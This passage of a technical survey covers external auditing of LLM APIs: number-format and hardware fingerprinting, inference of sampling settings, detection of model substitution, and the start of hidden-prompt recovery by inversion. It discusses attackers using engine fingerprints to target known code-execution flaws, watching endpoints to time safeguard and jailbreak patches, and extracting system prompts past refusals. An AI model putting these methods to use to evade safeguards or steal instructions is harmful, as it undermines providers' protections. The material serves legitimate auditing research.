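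In a worked example with five tokens, *w* is 3.1374:

| Token | Logprob | Logprob + *w* | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| line break | −1.012399 | 2.125 | 136/64 |
| "I" | −2.371774 | 0.765625 | 196/256 |
| space | −2.828806 | 0.308594 | 158/512 |
| "You" | −3.793649 | −0.65625 | −168/256 |
| "It" | −4.059275 | −0.921875 | −236/256 |

A number fits in BF16 if, ignoring its sign, it can be written as a whole number from 128 to 255 divided by a power of two, and all five logits can. If the first logit were 129/128, the next three would still fit, but the fifth would be −2.0390625, exactly halfway between two BF16 values, so the test would reject that candidate.

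The FP32 subtraction also rounds slightly, so the last sum in the table actually comes to −0.92187524. The test therefore accepts any value within 0.00001 of the grid.

More than one candidate can fit. Adding 1/64 to all five logits in the table gives another set of valid BF16 numbers, with *w* = 3.1530. The test still works because it needs only one candidate to fit. If the logits had been in FP32, a value between 1 and 2 would fall that close to the BF16 grid about one time in 390, and twenty values would almost never all do so by chance. The test checks the coarsest format first, then finer ones, and returns FP32 if none fits.

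Zhang, Rando and colleagues checked the method on GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, by rounding its logits to each format. On 100 prompts, the test misidentified FP8 E4M3 as FP8 E5M2 in 11% of cases. Both formats are so coarse that an error in *w* can shift every logit from a value in one format to a value in the other. For example, if *w* is too large by 1.375, logits of 1.625, 0.625 and −0.75 become 3, 2 and 0.625, all of which E5M2 can represent. Testing more prompts usually resolves the confusion.

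They then ran 100 short prompts on each of ten production models. The logprobs of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of Gemini 2.0 indicated FP32 on every prompt. Those of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions indicated BF16 on 97% to 100% of prompts. The researchers could not independently verify these results.

A BF16 result is stronger evidence than an FP32 result, because the test returns FP32 whenever the logits fit no coarser grid. A provider might compute logits in BF16 and then rescale them or subtract a penalty in FP32, which would move them off the BF16 grid. A non-standard number format would have the same effect. The difference between the GPT-4 and GPT-4o results could therefore come from one late step in the calculation.

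The test also covers only the numbers that enter the softmax. Earlier layers may run in other formats, so a BF16 result does not show whether the provider has compressed the weights. Rounding the logprobs or adding noise to them would defeat the test.

### Why the same model gives different results on different machines

The order of additions affects a floating-point sum, as the earlier example with 1000 and 4 showed. A GPU adds thousands of products by splitting the sum among many small processors and combining the partial results. How it splits the work depends on the type of GPU, the inference engine, and the attention backend, which is the code for the step that relates each token to earlier ones.

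*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of hardware affecting a numerical result. One 100 × 100 table is filled with 0.02 and another with 0.005. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the 10,000 products should give exactly 1, but in FP32 an Nvidia A100 gave 0.99999994 and an Nvidia H100 gave 0.99999905.

A language model performs billions of such operations for each token, and the differences can grow large enough to change an answer. Wimbauer and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. On an A100 with the SGLang engine, "Yes" had a probability of 0.3775 and "No" 0.6224. On an H100 with the TensorRT-LLM engine, "Yes" had 0.5622 and "No" 0.4378. On a third system, both had 0.4999.

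These probabilities imply gaps of 0.5, 0.25 and 0 between the two logits. The model ran in BF16, and if its top logits were between 16 and 32, for instance, they could differ only by multiples of 1/8. The round gaps therefore suggest that BF16 rounding made the disagreement larger.

Platform differences are useful to an outsider only if they can be told apart from the random variation caused by other users' traffic. This variation can be large. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times under greedy decoding and gave 80 different answers. In mixture-of-experts models, other users' requests can also affect which experts process a token.

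### Identifying the platform from logits

*Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) showed that differences between platforms are consistent enough to identify both hardware and software. Platforms that produce identical results belong to the same *equivalence class*, and no query can tell them apart. In the paper's tests, an Nvidia RTX 8000 and an RTX 2080 Ti, which have very similar designs, were in the same class. So were different versions of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, on the same GPU.

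One method uses inputs on the border between two answers. For an image classifier, an outsider adjusts an image until one platform labels it a frog and another labels it a plane, then submits it to the service to see which label it returns. This method needs no probabilities and worked well for images. It was unstable for language models because text cannot be changed in tiny steps as pixels can. The search also needed too much memory.

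For language models, they used the logits instead:

1. Ask the model for random words, which gives many tokens similar logits.
2. Collect the 256 highest logits for each token the model generates.
3. Split each number into its sign, exponent and mantissa.
4. Train a classifier on responses from known platforms, then apply it to responses from the service.

The classifier works because some bits in these numbers are 1 more often on one platform than on another. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues tested it on 18 combinations of three GPU types, two number formats and three versions of the attention code. With 256 requests per combination, it identified the right combination 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. It was right every time for the nine BF16 combinations and between 64% and 74% of the time for each FP16 combination.

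A more realistic test used rented cloud GPUs, with SGLang to serve the model and an OpenAI-style API to collect the outputs. Accuracy was 99.1% over 16 combinations and 96.4% in a comparison of chips from Nvidia, AMD and Amazon.

These results depend on training the classifier on a copy of the same model. When the researchers trained it on some language models and tested it on others, accuracy fell to between 22.7% and 60.3%, even though it had to distinguish only four number formats. Random guessing would give 25%. An outsider who does not know the model would therefore learn little this way.

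Preparation costs little for each platform, but the total grows with the number of candidates. Each class needed about 60,000 tokens, or less than $3 at the API prices that Zhang, Foerster and colleagues quote. Someone who only wants to identify the GPU can merge classes that differ only in software. Accuracy was still 98.5% when the 16 cloud combinations were merged into two GPU types. Batch size was harder to handle because the training data had to be collected at the target's batch size.

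### Identifying the platform from text alone

Most chat services return no logits, so Wimbauer and colleagues designed prompts for which tiny numerical differences would change the output text. They built 30 systems from four inference engines (vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and LMDeploy), six attention backends and three Nvidia GPUs (H100, A100 and L4). They ran three open models with three to seven billion parameters on each system.

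They used four types of prompt, each aimed at a different stage of the computation:

- *Rare-token prompts* hide an unusual string in unrelated text and ask the model to repeat it. The right token has close competitors, so small errors that build up during generation can change the result.
- *Yes/no prompts* ask a factual question that needs a one-word answer. Almost all the computation goes into reading the prompt, so a different answer points to that stage.
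- *Long-context prompts* hide a number in a text so long that the engine has to read it in several chunks.
- *Repetition prompts* ask for the same sentence 100 times, and the signal is how many times the model actually writes it. They exercise the cache in which the engine stores its earlier work.

The researchers turned each response into a number from 0 to 1, such as 1 for "yes" or the fraction of repetitions completed. They then trained separate classifiers to identify the engine, the attention backend and the GPU.

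| Component | Random guess | *T* = 0 | *T* = 0.3 | *T* = 0.6 | *T* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Attention backend | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
| GPU type | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

At temperature zero, as few as 113 prompts were enough to identify all three components, and about ten were enough to identify the engine alone. These prompts came from a collection of 6,950, and an attacker would have to run a similar collection on reference systems to find the useful ones.

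The test conditions made the perfect scores easier to achieve. Without sampling noise, each system gives the same answers every time, so the classifier only has to match them to its training data. Wimbauer and colleagues also kept every prompt at the same position in the batch, which a live service would not do.

A harder test applied classifiers trained on batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 to a batch size of 256. They identified the engine with 90% to 99% accuracy, depending on the model, and the GPU with 68% to 97% accuracy. Training on several batch sizes therefore seems to reduce the problem that Zhang, Foerster and colleagues found with logits.

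Accuracy at higher temperatures also varied widely between models. At *T* = 0.9, the classifier identified the engine 88% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B but only 57% for Llama-3.2-3B. Each identification used 50 responses per prompt, or at least 5,650 queries in total, although accuracy stopped improving after 10 to 20 responses per prompt.

The method assumes that the attacker knows the model and its system prompt. Wimbauer and colleagues point to other attacks that can recover both. When they used realistic chatbot instructions, which they assumed the attacker had extracted, accuracy at temperature zero stayed at about 99.7%.

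The attacker must also build a reference version of every candidate system. This is practical for open models served with open software, but not for closed providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because outsiders cannot copy their models and serving systems.

Accuracy also depended on the temperature. If the attacker trained the classifiers at one temperature above zero and the service used another, accuracy fell to between 38% and 49% for the engine and between 34% and 42% for the GPU. The GPU figures are hardly better than guessing. An attacker would therefore want to find out the sampling settings first.

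### Inferring the sampling settings

Customers who call a model through an API usually choose the sampling settings, but the operator of a chatbot chooses them for its users and may not publish them. Two settings are common besides temperature. *Top-k sampling* allows only the *k* most likely tokens. *Top-p sampling*, or nucleus sampling, allows the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In both cases, the software rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Top-k sampling is separate from top-k logprobs, which limit only what the API shows.

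In 2020, Tay and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the sampling method from a piece of generated text. Two methods from 2023 query the service directly instead. Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, assumed that an outsider knows the model's original probabilities for the two most likely tokens, *p*₁ and *p*₂. The outsider sends the same prompt many times and records how often each token appears, *p*′₁ and *p*′₂. The temperature is then

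$$T = \frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{\ln(p'_1/p'_2)}$$

In the three-token model from the first section, "yes" and "no" have original probabilities of 0.665 and 0.245, and the logarithm of their ratio is 1. Suppose they appear in 86.7% and 11.7% of answers. The logarithm of the ratio of these frequencies is 2, so the temperature is 1/2. With 1,000 answers, the standard error of this temperature estimate would be about 0.025. The formula still holds under top-k and top-p sampling as long as both tokens remain, because rescaling multiplies both frequencies by the same factor.

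To detect top-k sampling, Naseh and colleagues counted how many different tokens appeared. If the count is the same for several prompts, it is probably *k*. With top-p sampling, the number of allowed tokens varies with the prompt, but the rescaling can be used to estimate *p*. Suppose the temperature is 1 and *p* is 0.9. "Yes" and "no" together have a probability of 0.910, so the software drops "maybe" and "yes" appears 0.665/0.910 = 73.1% of the time. Dividing the original probability of "yes", 0.665, by its observed frequency, 0.731, gives 0.910, the total probability that the software kept. This is only an upper limit on *p*, because any value above 0.665 and up to 0.910 would produce the same output. Other prompts would narrow the range.

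Naseh and colleagues estimated that the whole procedure would cost between $0.80 and $40 for four versions of GPT-3. They tested it on settings they had chosen themselves and did not attack a real service.

Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested a real service in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*. They used prompts with many plausible answers of roughly equal probability, such as a request for random nouns. If the service uses top-k sampling and only 40 nouns appear, *k* is probably 40. For values of *k* up to 500, their estimates of *k* had an average error of 1.3 or less on three of four open models and 2.3 on the fourth. To distinguish top-k from top-p sampling, they compared a prompt with about 13 possible answers to one with about 500. Top-k sampling allows the same number of answers to both unless *k* is larger than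 the shorter list, whereas top-p sampling allows more answers to the prompt with the longer list.

When Ippolito and colleagues asked ChatGPT to roll a twenty-sided die, it gave only 14 of the 20 numbers. From four prompts of this kind, they estimated that ChatGPT used top-p sampling with *p* = 0.81. This is weak evidence about ChatGPT's settings. The four estimates ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, they relied on probabilities from versions of GPT-3, and nobody outside OpenAI could check them. ChatGPT may also have preferred certain numbers for reasons unrelated to truncation. Ippolito and colleagues add that the method could give misleading results for a service that reuses stored answers or sends requests to several different models.

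Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, needs only finished text and a reference model, with no repeated prompts. The reference model reads the text and computes the logits at each position. The estimate is the temperature at which the text would be most likely, and it satisfies

$$\sum_i z_{\text{chosen}}^{(i)} = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[z^{(i)} \mid T\right]$$

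The left side adds up the logits of the tokens that appear in the text. The right side adds up the average logits that sampling at temperature *T* would give. In the three-token model, this average is 1.85 at *T* = 0.5, 1.58 at *T* = 1 and 1.32 at *T* = 2. If the tokens in a text have an average logit of 1.58, the estimated temperature is 1.

Mikhaylovskiy generated 200-token texts with small and medium-sized open models at temperatures from almost 0 to 2.4. When the same model estimated the temperature from the text, most estimates were close to the true value in the middle of the range. They failed at low temperatures, because different settings then produce the same text. They were also wrong at high temperatures, which Mikhaylovskiy could not explain.

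With a different reference model, estimates were reasonably good among the Qwen, Llama and Granite models, especially within one family. For some pairs involving Gemma or Phi models, the estimates had almost no relation to the true values.

Text written by people shows how much error a mismatch can cause. People have no temperature setting, but with Qwen3 14B Base as the reference, the estimated temperature was 1.10 for jokes and 0.92 for Python code. A chatbot's estimated temperature could shift by a similar amount because of its subject matter. Top-k and top-p sampling, which the experiments did not include, would probably lower the estimate because they remove the unlikely tokens that indicate a high temperature.

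Customers often have an easier task, because they only need to check the settings that a provider claims to use. To show why such checks matter, Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug stopped the service from choosing the most likely tokens, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

Their test, Token-DiFR, relies on the fact that computers produce random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Many engines choose each token by adding random noise *g* to the logits, multiplied by the temperature, and taking the largest result:

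$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + T g_i)$$

A customer who knows the seed can generate the same noise on a trusted copy of the model and check which token the provider should have returned. The sampler multiplies the noise by the temperature *T*, adds it to the logits and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the logits of "yes" and "no" are 2 and 1, and the noise is 0 and 0.95. At *T* = 1 the totals are 2 and 1.95, so the sampler picks "yes". A provider that secretly uses *T* = 1.1 would get 2 and 2.045 and return "no", which is 0.05 below "yes" on the customer's copy. A rounding difference could also cause one such mismatch, so the test averages these margins over many tokens.

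Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a customer could distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on three open models. A few thousand tokens were enough for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the basic test failed when the customer accepted several types of GPU as legitimate, because ordinary differences between the GPUs hid the effect. It worked when the customer's hardware and software matched the provider's, or when the researchers gave more weight to rare large misses.

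Without a shared seed, the customer can measure how improbable the provider's tokens are, on average, under the trusted copy, but the provider can manipulate this average more easily. Karvonen and colleagues compressed a model's weights to four bits and adjusted the temperature until the average matched the original model's. The average then barely revealed the compression, but Token-DiFR still detected it.

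### What attackers and customers gain

An attacker who knows the inference engine can look up its security flaws and try those first. Wimbauer and colleagues list two flaws from 2026 in vLLM and one in SGLang, each of which lets an attacker run code on the server. They did not attempt such an attack. They also tested only one version of each engine, so their results do not show whether the fingerprint can distinguish a patched version from a vulnerable one.

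The sampling settings may be worth more to a competitor than the name of the engine. Naseh and colleagues calculate that a company would pay $63,000 for human judges to compare nine combinations of settings. A rival could copy the winning combination for a few dollars.

Customers can use the platform tests to check whether they are getting the hardware they pay for. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues add that unexpected hardware could indicate weaker security or a server in the wrong country. Finding the expected hardware would not rule out either problem, because the same type of GPU can be in another country or run with its security features off.

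The methods suit these customers better than attackers, who must first discover the model, system prompt and temperature. Someone who rents an open model knows which model it should be, writes the system prompt and can often set the temperature to zero, where the text-based method works best.

Customers still have to decide which differences are acceptable. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, running Qwen3-30B-A3B at full quality on a different inference engine changed the outputs about as much as storing the model's cache in FP8 did. A customer can't tell from a difference of that size alone whether the provider is cutting costs or using other software.

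## Detecting which model is served and when it changes

A customer with a trusted copy of a model can check a provider's outputs against it, but most customers have no such copy. They can still ask whether two endpoints behave alike, an endpoint being a model as one provider serves it. They can also compare one endpoint with itself at an earlier date. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat both questions as a *two-sample test*. The tester collects outputs from two sources, whose output distributions for a prompt *x* are *P* and *Q*, and tests the hypothesis

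$$H_0:\; P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$$

for the chosen prompts. The test rejects *H*₀ if the two sets of outputs differ by more than chance would explain. Its significance level is the rate of false alarms when nothing differs, and its power is the chance of detecting a real difference.

### Logprob tracking

If an endpoint returns logprobs, one output token per request is enough for a sensitive test. Chauvin and colleagues call their method *logprob tracking*:

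1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the top-k logprobs. Do this *N* times for each source.
2. If a token is missing from one response's top *k*, give it the lowest logprob in that response, because its true value cannot be higher.
3. Average each token's logprob over the *N* responses from each source.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each of the *n* tokens, and average these differences:

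$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

5. Pool all 2*N* responses, split them at random into two groups of *N*, and recompute *S*. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an *S* at least as large as the real one.

The averaging in step 3 reduces the fluctuations that batching and GPU changes cause between identical requests. If a logprob fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.02, the average of ten has a standard error of 0.006, so a shift of 0.04 is easy to see.

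Suppose an endpoint returns the logprobs of "yes" and "no", and a customer sends three requests on Monday and three on Friday:

| | "yes" | "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | −0.40, −0.41, −0.42 | −1.43, −1.41, −1.39 |
| Monday's average | −0.41 | −1.41 |
| Friday | −0.44, −0.45, −0.46 | −1.35, −1.33, −1.31 |
| Friday's average | −0.45 | −1.33 |

The differences are 0.04 and 0.08, so *S* is 0.06. There are 20 ways to split six responses into two groups of three. Only the real split and its mirror image give an *S* as large as 0.06, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. That is not significant at the usual 5% level, even though the two days' values do not overlap. With ten responses a day there are 184,756 splits, and the same separation would give a p-value of about 0.00001.

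### How small a change the test can detect

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure sensitivity. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding random noise to them, each at several strengths. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and mixed the test prompts with simulated traffic to reproduce the fluctuations of a live service.

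They compared logprob tracking with two methods that need only text: Gao and colleagues' test, described below, and a measure of accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that comparing the original model with an altered one gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

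| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one sample per prompt every hour. At that rate, ten new samples take ten hours to collect.

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the overall scores alone do not establish that logprob tracking is more accurate than the algebra questions. The difference in cost is clear, however, and logprob tracking also did better on the smallest changes. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, whereas one in 16 had to be deleted for the algebra questions to reliably detect the change, and half for model equality testing. The choice of prompt made little difference, as prompts of up to 33 tokens improved the AUC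 by only about 0.01 over the prompt "x".

All the TinyChange variants alter a model's weights, so the scores are weak evidence of how well any of these methods would detect a new system prompt, filter or inference engine.

LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect. Chauvin and colleagues explain this by the size of the update, which they measured as the distance between the original and fine-tuned weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B:

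| Training steps | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000043 | 0.000013 |
| 16 | 0.000000095 | 0.00013 |
| 256 | 0.000014 | 0.0035 |

By this measure, 256 steps of LoRA moved the model about as far as one step of full fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues argue that a LoRA update is smaller because it has low rank, so at best it keeps only the largest components of the full update.

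LoRA's low rank can explain only part of a 3,000-fold gap. In a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns, the eight largest components make up at least √(8/1000), or 9%, of the full update's size, so keeping only those would shrink the update at most elevenfold. Much of the rest is probably due to the training set-up, which used the same very low learning rate for both methods and applied LoRA only to the attention layers. Developers often train LoRA at higher rates, which would make the updates easier to detect.

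### Monitoring live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's 24 responses with the previous day's, so both sets should reflect the same daily rise and fall in traffic. They reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the model to stay the same. The rule flagged none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

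The true number of changes could be much higher. An *S* of 1.0 means that the typical token's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7, and many of the subtle changes in TinyChange would probably shift probabilities by less than that.

No provider confirmed any of the 37. The researchers asked four of them about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

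### Comparing the text alone

Fewer than a quarter of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues surveyed return logprobs. For the others, a customer has to compare the generated text. Long answers rarely repeat exactly, so Gao and colleagues compare them position by position. Their similarity measure *k* counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

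$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,q)]$$

where *y* and *y′* are answers from the first source and *q* and *q′* are answers from the second. It is large if answers resemble others from the same source more than they resemble answers from the other source.

Suppose one endpoint answers a question "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, while another gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the first endpoint match with probability 0.82, and two from the second match with probability 0.50. An answer from the first matches an answer from the second with probability 0.50. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32.

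The measure can miss differences. If one model writes "red car" or "blue bus" with equal probability, and another writes "red bus" or "blue car" with equal probability, the MMD is zero because both models use each word equally often at each position.

Gao and colleagues tested models with 25 prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, using an average of ten answers per prompt. At a significance level of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models they had compressed or watermarked. It also detected fine-tuning after 42 training steps, with power above 50%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model.

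The lower score on TinyChange probably reflects subtler changes. Random sampling also adds far more variation to the text than rounding adds to logprobs.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models with the weights that Meta had published. They counted an endpoint as faithful if it matched those weights at either 16-bit or 32-bit precision. Their test flagged 11 endpoints, including all four from Perplexity. On the Wikipedia prompts, the outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Liang, one of the co-authors, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

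Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, introduced B3IT, a cheaper text-only test. It uses *border inputs*, prompts whose two most likely first tokens are tied or nearly tied. At temperature zero, an ordinary prompt always gives the same first token, but a border input can give either of the two because rounding breaks the tie differently from one request to the next.

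A small change in the model usually breaks the tie for good. Suppose "yes" and "no" have equal logits, and an update raises "yes" by 0.01. At temperature 1, the probability of "yes" goes from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting that would take a huge number of samples. At a temperature of 0.001 it goes from 50% to 99.995%. For two tokens, the signal-to-noise ratio that determines the power of the best possible test is

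$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,g^2}{T^2}$$

where *p* is the probability of the first token and *g* measures how strongly the update moves the gap between the logits. If the tokens are tied, *p*(1 − *p*) stays at 1/4 and the ratio grows without limit as *T* approaches zero. If they are not tied, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks exponentially and the ratio falls to zero.

B3IT finds border inputs by sending short prompts three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer. It samples each of these 50 times as a reference and later draws three more answers. If a prompt's two answers are still equally likely, all three draws will match a quarter of the time by chance, so B3IT combines five prompts.

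On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model equality testing cost $67 to reach 0.88, even at temperature zero. Logprob tracking is still much cheaper where logprobs are available.

The researchers searched 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one border input on 78% of them. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of these changes occurred when the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

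### Identifying a model from one-word answers

An outsider who detects a difference still needs reference data on many models to identify which one is answering. One-word answers are an inexpensive way to collect it, because models asked for a random number strongly favor certain numbers, and the favorites differ between models. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) found that Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time when asked for a number from 1 to 100, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53.

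Bruckner put ten such questions, in four languages, to 165 models available through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Each model answered each question 15 or 30 times in each language, and the whole collection cost $34.44. To compare two models, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answer distributions:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(P) - \tfrac12 H(Q)$$

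*H* is the entropy in bits. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. It is 0.31 between a model that always outputs 42 and one that outputs 42 and 47 equally often.

The median divergence, averaged over all the questions, was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the test rejected 7.3% of honest claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. About 120 answers were enough for an error rate of 10.6%.

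These error rates are too high to support an accusation. If 5 of 100 endpoints served a substitute, the test would flag four or five of them and about seven of the other 95. The 7.3% false positive rate is also optimistic, because both halves of a model's answers came from the same period and the same mix of providers. When Bruckner compared the same model at different providers, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880.

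Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, used everyday requests such as "Name a smell" and identified the exact model, out of 94, from 40 one-word answers in 92.5% of trials. The method keeps a count of each model's past answers and picks the model with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(m) = \sum_i \log \frac{r_i + 0.1}{R_i + 0.1\,V_i}$$

The sum has one term for each new answer. For answer *i*, *r*ᵢ is how often model *m* has given the same answer to that question before, *R*ᵢ is its total number of recorded answers to the question, and *V*ᵢ is one more than the number of distinct answers recorded across all the models. The 0.1 prevents one unfamiliar answer from ruling a model out. Suppose one model said "petrichor" in six of its eight answers and another in none of its eight. A new answer of "petrichor" then favours the first model by 6.1 to 0.1, or 61 to 1.

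A single longer answer can also be enough to identify a model. *NumPrint*, the benchmark in *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026), contains integer sequences from 51 models. A trained classifier identified the correct model from one sequence of 294 integers in 92.72% of cases. Both results assume that the model is one of the candidates. Parikh's method would assign an unknown model to its nearest relative.

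### What a detected change proves

A rejected *H*₀ is evidence that two output distributions differ on the tested prompts. New weights, a new system prompt, a safeguard, another type of GPU or an update to the inference engine could each cause that difference. Chauvin and colleagues state that logprob tracking does not distinguish these causes. One of their 37 changes was probably cosmetic, because the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. This suggests a change in how the service converts tokens to text.

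Hidden prompts are an especially common source of confusion. *AgentProv* (2026), which audits providers by the tools their models call, warns that a significant difference does not prove substitution. Parikh cites its finding that adding a system prompt made two equality tests, including Gao and colleagues', reject models that had not been substituted 67% and 53% of the time.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to unofficial APIs and cautions that passing it does not certify that a provider serves the model faithfully, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. Logprob tracking examines only the first token, so it could miss a provider that shortens its answers at busy times.

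Combining a difference test with identification narrows the possibilities. Parikh audited 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter. A difference test flagged 22 of them as unlike other providers' versions of the same model, but 18 of the 22 still matched the model they claimed to be. For the other four, Parikh gathered more evidence by changing settings, asking the models about themselves and comparing the number of input tokens on the bill:

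| Claimed model | Closest match | Further evidence | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | Named itself Gemma; bills matched Gemma's token counts | Another model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | Other providers' K2.5 also matched K2 with reasoning off | Reasoning turned off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 in two of three runs | 12 extra input tokens on every message | Unresolved |
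| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Varied between runs | 79 extra input tokens; unusual style of reasoning | Unresolved |

The Llama case is strong because three independent kinds of evidence agree. But the provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release, without addressing the token counts. The endpoint later disappeared from OpenRouter. The Kimi case shows that a setting can look like a model substitution. Parikh could not rule out that the provider was serving the older Kimi K2, because either would produce the same answers.

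Where logprobs are available, the subspace test described earlier can help distinguish a changed output layer from a changed prompt. A public changelog is more direct, but it depends on the provider.

### The timing of a safeguard update

Chauvin and colleagues mention new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, as one reason providers modify their models. An attacker who had published or used a jailbreak could monitor the endpoint for a change soon afterwards. A change would suggest that the provider had noticed and responded, and its date would indicate how quickly. The attacker would also know when to start testing for new weaknesses. If nothing changed, the old jailbreak might still work.

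The rate of flagged changes gives a rough idea of how often coincidence would mislead such an attacker. At 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, the chance of an unrelated change at a given endpoint in any given week is less than 2%. Someone watching all 189 endpoints would see about three unrelated changes a week. A more sensitive threshold would flag more changes that had nothing to do with safety.

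The method would also miss many safeguard updates. A separate filter that lets the letter "x" through does not alter the model's logprobs, so the provider could replace the filter without changing *S*. The method would detect only safeguards that change the model's weights or system prompt. Bruckner leaves refusals out of the fingerprint so that changes in the safety layer do not affect it. An attacker interested in that layer would instead track refusals on prompts close to the filter's threshold.

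No change detected by logprob tracking or B3IT has been linked to a safeguard update. The one change that a changelog confirmed was a model replacement, and the providers that answered Chauvin and colleagues' questions would not discuss causes. Both methods could plausibly detect safeguard updates, but these experiments did not test this. Customers can still rerun their own safety tests whenever either method detects a change, even if they don't know the cause.

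## Recovering hidden instructions from next-token probabilities

A change in an endpoint's logprobs can reveal that an operator has edited the system prompt, but not the new text. Operators often want to keep that text private. It may set out which topics a chatbot must avoid, when it should refuse and what other safeguards check its answers, which would help an attacker get around these rules. A competitor could also use the prompt to copy the product. But people can have legitimate reasons to want the prompt too. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) argues that hidden prompts make language models harder to scrutinise and regulate.

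The simplest way to recover hidden instructions is to ask the model to repeat them, but developers train chat models to decline. *Language model inversion* instead reconstructs the prompt from its effects on the model's outputs, so it can work even when the model refuses.

### Traces of earlier text

The internal vector *h* depends on all the preceding text, so a single early word can slightly change the probability of every token in the vocabulary, including tokens the model will almost never choose.

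Morris and colleagues measured how long these effects last. They replaced one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym, then compared Llama 2 7B's next-token probabilities before and after the swap at various distances from it. One of their measures was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which weights each token's change by its probability:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

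The other was the number of bits that differed when they stored both sets of probabilities as 16-bit numbers. Far from the swap, the divergence could shrink to almost zero while many bits still differed, because most of the remaining differences were in the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

Suppose replacing a word in the hidden instructions with a synonym changes three next-token probabilities from 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001 to 0.9, 0.0998 and 0.0002. The KL divergence is only about 0.00003, and a reader of the generated text would not notice the change. But the third token's probability has doubled, which raises its logprob by 0.69.

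### The first inverter

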